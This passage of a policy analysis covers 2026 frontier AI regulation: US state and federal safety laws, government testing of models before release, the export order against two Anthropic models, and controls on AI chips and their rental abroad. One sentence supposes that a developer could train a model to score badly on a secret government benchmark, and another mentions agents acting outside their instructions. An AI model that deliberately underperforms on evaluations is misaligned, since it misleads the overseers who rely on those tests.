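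In California, Alder exceeds both the compute and the revenue thresholds. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A violation could cost it up to $1 million, which it earns in about 15 hours. From January 2027, New York will require similar documents and much faster incident reports. If Illinois's audit rule covers Alder, it will also need an outside auditor from 2028.

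Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder's tier would depend on its spending. If it had spent $1.5 billion on AI development over three years, it would be a large developer and would need a safety framework and an annual audit. At $800 million it would need neither, and because the bill as introduced would displace state laws on these subjects, no American law would require Alder to publish a safety framework. Alder would not need an IVO in either case, because three years at its current revenue would bring in $1.8 billion, well short of the $5 billion threshold.

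Suppose Alder discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone has stolen its model's weights. The FRONTIER Act would give it until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell the Commerce Department. If Alder had signed the safety and security chapter of the EU Code, it would have until Saturday to report to the AI Office. New York would also require a report within 72 hours if the theft met the state's definition of an incident. California would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury, and by then the thief might have had the model for months.

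### Do these laws require safety or only disclosure?

Critics can object that the American laws mostly require a developer to describe what it does, however unsafe that may be. New York's amendments support this objection, because they removed the one rule that would have made some deployments illegal. A company could publish a weak framework, follow it exactly, release a dangerous model and still comply with SB 53. The EU requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and signatories to the Code's safety chapter may not go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the developers propose the criteria for what is acceptable.

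Supporters reply that publishing a promise gives it legal force, since California can now seek a penalty from a large developer that skips a test it promised to run. Employees can also compare the published framework with what they see at work, and the law protects them if they report a serious danger. This improves on a voluntary policy, and it works best when the company has promised something specific.

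Penalties for broken promises may also discourage companies from making specific ones. The Attorney General can check a numerical limit like xAI's, but a promise to keep risks "acceptable" leaves much more room for argument, so a company's lawyers are likely to prefer the vaguer wording. Supporters of disclosure would then get more legally enforceable frameworks, but with fewer specific commitments in them.

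The FRONTIER Act would partly address this problem by requiring the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for every framework within 180 days of enactment, so developers could not simply write their own standard. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for having IVOs assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate, without fixing detailed technical standards in law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, also supports the bill's "strong auditing provisions", in comments carried by Capitol Releases, though she wants further changes.

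Much would depend on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write these requirements, license the IVOs and review the incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing so little to set up the office that must perform these and other duties. The bill provides for the Under Secretary's appointment in a single line among its definitions. It lets the office charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration, but not the harder work of judging frameworks and auditors.

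The bill also lacks two protections that its supporters might expect. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft would have protected employee whistleblowers. The introduced FRONTIER Act has no such provision, although anyone can report an incident to the government confidentially. The Act also does not clearly require a developer to carry out an IVO's recommendations. The developer must say what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO must say whether that is enough. If the IVO finds the response inadequate, the Commerce Secretary can suspend the model only when a catastrophe is "present or impending". Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is that close.

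## The case for government control over individual releases

Some people think the government should be able to step in before a developer releases a dangerous model, much earlier than the FRONTIER Act would allow. In 2026, the Trump administration began to exercise such control without waiting for Congress. It set up a testing scheme for new models, used export law to take two of them off the market, and tried to shut their developer out of defence work.

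### Why the state might need a say

Developers know their own models best, but they know less about the people who might use them in an attack. Suppose a model can break into a type of industrial controller. The developer can measure how often it succeeds, but an intelligence agency may know that half the country's water plants use that controller and that a hostile government has spent years looking for a way into it. The agency can't share all of this with the developer, because many of the developer's employees lack security clearance. If the decision to release a model depends on classified information, a government official has to take part in it.

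This argument is strongest for cyberattacks and weapons, where the danger depends on what an enemy is planning. It is much weaker for the risk of losing control of a model, because most of the evidence about that risk is in the developer's own records.

Supporters also point out that nobody can undo a dangerous release. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can go on running the model whatever the government later orders. But customers reach most of the leading American models through the developer's own servers, so the developer can switch them off within hours. Switching a model off can't reverse an attack that has already happened, but it limits the damage from a mistaken release. The case for approval in advance is therefore stronger for open models than for hosted ones.

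Companies in other dangerous industries already need permission to release their products. Sanger (2026) notes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that drug companies can't approve their own drugs and Boeing can't certify its own planes. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the models it helps create. However, drug regulators can rely on decades of agreement about what a clinical trial should show, and there is no such agreement on which test results make a frontier model too dangerous to release.

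Commercial pressure may make developers too quick to approve a model, but moving the decision to the government could make approval too cautious. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will get the blame, while hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost if the official holds back a safe one.

### Testing before release

The administration's change of course began with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. It gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House objected when Anthropic planned to add another 70, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve both these users and the government. No published rule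 gave the White House the power to veto Anthropic's choice of customers.

In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. Anthropic and OpenAI had been submitting models to the department voluntarily since 2024.

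Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June after postponing an earlier version. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that the earlier version asked developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release. The final order cut the period to 30 days. An analysis on Mondaq calls this a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

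Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), government agencies first build a classified benchmark that tests how good a model is at cyberattack and related skills, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, then decides whether a particular model has reached that score. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

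The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. The threshold also depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing viruses could fall outside the scheme, even though California's SB 53 and the companies' own frameworks treat biological weapons as a central risk.

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major companies refuse or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that collecting sensitive details of the most advanced models in federal systems would make those systems an attractive target.

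The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different concern, that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none. A bank that gets early access can use the model to fix its systems before attackers have anything similar, so being a trusted partner could be very valuable.

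The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported an official's confirmation two days later but gave no details of the contents. The White House then met with industry, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it planned to give the details only to companies taking part. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not tell, among other things, which models it covers.

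Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn what the NSA fears. But these reasons don't explain why the procedure has to be secret too. The government could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a developer can challenge it without revealing any test questions.

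More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework in September. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The largest companies could then prepare for a review whose terms their smaller rivals had never seen. This could help established firms even if no official meant to favour them.

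National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that three federal agencies issued on 16 October for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing. One of the agencies was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the testing centre CAISI. The practices include a risk assessment before a training run or deployment, but the company's own leadership decides whether to go ahead.

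### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, a version of the more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use, on 9 June. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) says both the American and British governments had reviewed it before release.

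At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and its own employees. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes' notice. A chatbot provider doesn't normally know its users' citizenship, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they now need to check users' citizenship.

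Officials feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). The letter gave no details of the concern. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the order apparently followed a complaint from Amazon. It also criticises the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company would comply but thought the order was a misunderstanding. It argued that a narrow weakness did not justify withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in arguing this, but the difficulty is real because no developer can promise that nobody will ever get around its safeguards. A workable standard needs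 a threshold for how serious a weakness can be, and the letter did not include one.

Anthropic itself said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory tests by a qualified third party, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI systems that speed up AI research.

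On 26 June, the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

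### Was access to a model an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those sales are clearly exports because the chips and equipment leave the country. It is less clear that anything has been exported when a person in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, because that person receives only an answer.

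Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the export regulations, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States may be making a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule applies only if the company "releases" the technology, and an ordinary user never sees a model's weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not enough to count as a release, in line with its earlier advice on cloud computing.

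The government might answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. However, the regulations do not count giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. *Harvard Law Review* doubts that the possibility of distillation should carry more weight than the possibility of such reverse engineering.

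The letter's scope was also odd. It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users from a list of countries that includes Russia and China, yet it cut off foreign nationals from every country, including civilians in places like Canada. It also cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. That power seems a closer fit, but it doesn't settle whether answering a question is an export.

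*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the government's legal authority for the controls plausible but the facts murky. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a court to rule while the models were still offline. Even a legally doubtful order can get results, because a developer losing customers every day has good reason to negotiate before a judge rules.

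### A request that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's next launch suggests that other developers had noticed. On 26 June, the company previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI had shared the partners' names with officials, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government had vetted them. On 8 July, the administration cleared a broad release, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

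Nobody ordered OpenAI to wait, but it received the request no more than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models offline, or while that order was a threat to the industry. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the June order.

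The evidence for government control over individual releases is strong for June and July, when two leading developers in a row could not release a model widely until officials agreed. The evidence is weaker for the months since, because the framework is secret and outsiders can't tell whether a developer that followed it felt free to refuse.

### The Pentagon and its supplier

The government is also a large customer, and in February 2026 it disputed contract terms with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI signed its own agreement to supply AI for classified systems.

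Procurement law provides this label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. Besides ending a contract with the supplier, the label may require defence contractors to keep the supplier's products out of their military work. A company that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers could find it simpler to drop the supplier altogether.

The Pentagon has a serious argument about the contract. Voters can remove a government that misuses its army but have no such control over a software company. Many people would rather have Congress and the courts limit the use of weapons than leave that to a supplier's terms of service. But this argument supports buying from another supplier, as the Pentagon did. It's harder to see why a disagreement over contract terms would make an American company likely to be used for sabotage.

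Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another statute. In August, the Center for American Progress said the administration was still fighting over the label in federal courts.

This dispute concerned use rather than release, but it affects how much people trust the other two powers. In February, the government punished a developer for keeping restrictions on its models, and in June it took the same developer's models offline because their restrictions seemed too weak. Each decision may have been defensible on its own, but together they show that government control can push a developer towards less caution as well as more, depending on what officials want at the time.

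### China's filing system

China has required approval for public AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use that the public cannot access. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is officially a filing, but it works much like a licence because the regulator can test the model and send the application back.

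The tests are unusually specific. A technical document from February 2024 requires providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a provider can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the process, and it had registered 302 by the end of 2024.

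A Chinese provider can therefore learn much more about the process in advance than an American developer left out of the White House's preview. But the first group of risks in the document concerns content that violates "core socialist values", including threats to state power and national unity. Making a model refuse questions about Tiananmen Square does not make it less useful to hackers. China's system shows that a government can review hundreds of services before they reach the public, but also that it can use the same review to control what people read.

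The American order tests for cyber capabilities instead, and Chinese law has no equivalent of the First Amendment. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) think the United States could still regulate AI better at home, as China and European states do, without stifling competition. They are much more sceptical that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading.

### Political control or a gap in the law

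Opponents of case-by-case control worry most about who will hold the power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool, however good the intentions behind it. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a rival company in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but secret criteria would make such abuses hard to detect.

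Anthropic's case is real, but it does not prove that the government had political motives. Transformer says that the government's bad relationship with the company makes it hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or out of dislike. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The later request to OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the Pentagon, also suggests that the government was worried about more than one company. But if officials do not publish a test or their reasons, even a justified order will look like a reprisal.

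The administration's defenders can argue that a dangerous frontier model could appear before Congress passes a law on such models, which it has not yet done. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government falls back on emergency export controls and private pressure because it has no standard process for judging a model or imposing a proportionate remedy. In June, for example, restricting the models' cyber functions might have been enough while Anthropic and the government investigated.

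The gap is a good reason to have an emergency power, but a weaker reason for this particular use of one. Without any new law, the government could have raised objections when it reviewed Fable 5 before launch, and officials could, when they sent the order, have told Anthropic what they had found.

Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system through the June order without some authority from Congress. Congress could give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, as the Center for American Progress proposes, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. If courts treat a model's answers as speech, the First Amendment might require some of these protections even if Congress did not. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films because the censor did not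 have to justify a ban promptly before a judge. A law on AI models that followed this precedent would let officials act immediately but require them to show a court their evidence soon afterward, in a closed hearing if it was classified.

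## The case for controlling chips and computing power

A government can order a model withdrawn only after someone has built it, and the order works only on companies under the government's jurisdiction. A government that controls the supply of chips can act earlier, and can slow down developers in countries where its laws don't apply.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the standard argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Suppliers can withhold chips, but it is much harder to restrict access to data, algorithms or trained models. Computing power is also easy to measure and report. A few companies dominate the main steps in making the chips, including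 design, fabrication and the extreme ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits.

These properties let a government see who is developing advanced AI and influence who can build it. A rule that binds a handful of suppliers affects all their customers. The argument is strongest for training large new models, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Chip controls therefore do much less to stop someone who has stolen a model's weights. The controls also work only while buyers can't get comparable chips elsewhere.

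### Limits on performance

The United States began restricting AI chips by performance in October 2022. The first rules depended partly on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, so a manufacturer could comply by slowing the connections without slowing the processor. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security switched a year later to "performance density", which compares a chip's performance with its area. This measure also catches small chips that could be combined into a powerful cluster. To stop shipments through third countries, the 2023 rules extended licence requirements to 43 countries.

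Performance here means total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. A chip that does twice as many operations with half as many bits in each gets the same score.

Later rules covered more of the supply chain. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes new controls on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI processor fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Without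 such checks, a Chinese company could design a powerful chip and order it from a foreign foundry.

### Choosing countries and buyers

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to decide how many chips each country could have. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 to wartime rationing. The rule gave eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, almost unlimited access, and gave none to China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. It set national caps for dozens of other countries, such as India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates.

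Buyers had ways around the caps. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception that allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s. A company could also seek approval to build data centres around the world if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

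The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the rule's quotas covered a vast range of mainstream products, regardless of how buyers intended to use them. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

The announcement left some doubt about whether the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that outsiders did not know how many chips had gone to such subsidiaries in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

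The administration judges sales to China one buyer at a time. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS considers applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The seller must show that the exports won't delay any American order. The number of chips it sends to China and Macau can't exceed half the number it has shipped to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips are exported.

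The buyer must also vet its own customers and keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The application must list remote users with links to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

Case-by-case licensing depends heavily on how well officials know the buyers. According to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China.

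### Renting chips abroad

The November rule on remote access covers Chinese companies that rent chips instead of buying them. Its limit of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H200s, is low. At full speed, that many chips would need just over two years to perform the 10^26 operations in California's definition of a frontier model, and real training runs never reach full speed. The rule therefore also affects companies that want to train much smaller models or run existing ones.

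BIS adds up the computing power that restricted customers get from a single data centre or from several "linked" ones, which share work as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rented 400 H200s at each of two linked sites would exceed the limit, but it could apparently rent 700 at each of several unconnected sites without exceeding it. Those chips would be useful for answering customers' questions, but much less so for one big training run, which needs fast connections between chips.

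The rule also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. According to National Law Review, a data centre in Malaysia that starts renting existing chips to a Chinese company above the limit needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt as long as the exporter tells BIS about the arrangement.

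BIS sees a high risk that advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil will end up with prohibited users, so suppliers need a licence to send them there even if no Chinese customer is involved. They don't need one if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but they must then send BIS monthly reports on the chips. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

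BIS says that some of these rentals were already illegal. Its 2023 rule required a licence to export chips to a third country "for" a company based in China, and BIS now says this covers chips whose computing power goes to such a company. This will probably surprise many companies in the region, according to National Law Review. According to WilmerHale, BIS applies the 2023 rule where a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and the agency wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

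Much now depends on the checks that data centres make on their customers. A data centre can easily ask for registration papers, but will find it much harder to discover that a customer in Dubai is training a model for a laboratory in Shenzhen.

### Checking where a chip is

Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server could help show whether someone has smuggled it. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the exchange takes four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Whatever its owner did, a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

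The test can show that a chip is close to the server, but not that it is far away. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum, and a busy network adds further delay, so a chip in the right place can seem farther away than it is. The server therefore has to be fairly near the data centre. If a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key, another machine near the server can respond in the chip's place. An unplugged chip doesn't respond, so investigators can see that something may be wrong but not where the chip has gone. A chip that is lawfully in Malaysia will pass the test even if a Chinese company is renting it.

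As introduced in May 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip product. Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered a choice of methods, including timed signals from a trusted server, visits to the data centre, and regular certificates from an American company that controls the chips. Visits avoid the problem of slow connections, but a smuggler could move the chips between visits.

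The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. According to PolicyRisk, the bill would require licence holders to report credible signs that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

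Nvidia and other companies had objected, through an industry group, that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a chip's location for US government audits. This makes it harder to argue that tracking can't work at all, but it doesn't show whether the software would still report the right location if a chip's owner tried to falsify it.

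### The bills in the defence package

Congress may soon write several of these controls into law through the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act received the last approval they needed from congressional leaders on 3 December. The final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass the package. Her anonymous sources said the three measures had changed very little.

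The Chip Security Act is now set to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would have American officials negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose US controls on those countries' companies. Companies would need permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier version of the bill would have banned such servicing.

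The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would limit the executive's freedom to approve chip sales. It calls a data-centre chip "restricted" if its total processing performance (TPP) is 21,000 or more. It also restricts any data-centre chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and has a TPP of at least 4,800, so Nvidia could not design a new chip for China just below the higher limit. For less powerful chips, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. The bill would also cancel existing licences for sales to Chinese companies, and the department would have to refuse new ones until it had given Congress a national AI strategy.

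In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House's own version by 42 votes to 2. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that Congress could use the 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution. A president can veto a joint resolution, which weakens this check.

Accounts differ on how long the final version of the bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland says at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent. Both say the bill now also covers remote access. The White House supplied the language on overseas data centres without endorsing the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

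### What the chip rules are for

Most of these controls exist because of American rivalry with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated aim in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is to restrict technology that China could use to modernise its military. In his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Senator Jim Banks, the bill's main Senate sponsor, speaks of winning a race and keeping "American AI dominance". Before approving a licence under his bill, officials would have to certify that it would not harm America's lead in total computing power, but they would not have to address how safely the buyer develops its models.

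These rules don't limit what an American company with 100,000 Blackwell chips can train. Supporters can reply that a lead over China gives American developers time to be careful, but the rules don't require developers to use the time that way. A company can just as easily use its extra chips to train the next model sooner.

Chip controls could serve safety more directly. A government could require operators of very large clusters to report their training runs, or make permission to use the chips depend on safety tests. Some proposed treaties would cap the computing power that any developer could use. The current export rules do none of this, but the records they produce could help a government do so later.

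### Limits from the power grid

Grid operators, states and local governments also limit computing power, usually because they worry about the cost and supply of electricity. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause can delay a frontier developer just as a chip shortage can, but it applies equally to careful and reckless developers, and either can look for power in another state.

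A new federal law tries to protect electricity customers while speeding up construction. Neenan's *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026) reports that under the law, which Trump signed on 3 December, regulators will require new data centres to have a plan either to pay for the extra electricity demand or to build their own power sources. The law also sets deadlines for federal environmental reviews and a 150-day limit for challenging decisions in court, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). Communities may therefore have fewer ways to stop a project they oppose. A developer that can afford its own power station gets an advantage over one that can't, regardless of how safe its models are.

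### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia and its supporters argue that the controls hurt American companies more than they hurt China. In late 2025, Huang called an earlier bill, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips, "detrimental" to the United States. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that overseas sales help pay for the next generation of chips, and that customers who choose a country's chips tend to adopt its software and services as well. He adds that customers are hard to win back once they have invested in a competing system.

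He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Some officials share part of this view. When the government allowed H200 sales, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026).

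Supporters of the controls reply that the number of chips matters less than how powerful they are. A March alert from FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bills, quotes former official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap will grow to 17 times by 2027. If the fivefold gap applied to every chip Huawei shipped, its 572,000 chips would have the computing power of about 114,000 of the best American ones. The satellite comparison is also imperfect, because the United States and its allies restrict the machines that Chinese companies need to make better chips.

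Chinese developers report a shortage of computing power. Lin Junyang, who led AI work at Alibaba, said the American advantage might be "one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times (quoted in FDD Action, 2026). His estimate is stronger evidence than an American campaigner's would be, because he had no obvious reason to help the case for export controls. But it doesn't show how much of the gap the controls caused, because American companies have also spent enormous sums on data centres at home.

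Both sides may be partly right, because the controls can hold back Chinese developers now while giving Huawei a protected market in which to improve. Nvidia has also kept some of its Chinese business. It tells investors to expect no revenue from China, but it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

Smuggling makes the effect of export controls harder to judge. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Commerce agents spent months investigating it before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department didn't add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them, until 23 November 2026. Listing a company doesn't prove that it smuggled anything, but if the allegations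 are true, the response came very late. The House select committee on China called another smuggling case a "wake-up call", according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

The new rental rule could make smuggling more tempting. When Chinese companies could apparently rent advanced chips legally in Malaysia or Singapore, they had less reason to risk smuggling them into China. If the rule works, some of that demand will probably move to the black market, and the United States will need a reliable way to tell where its chips have gone.

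## The case for one light national standard

Only the federal government can restrict chip exports, but states can regulate the companies that use those chips at home. The Trump administration, much of the technology industry and some members of Congress want a single national standard to replace at least some state AI laws, and the administration wants that standard to be light. Since May 2025, supporters have tried to achieve this by statute, executive order, lawsuit and agency statement.

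### Why supporters want one rulebook

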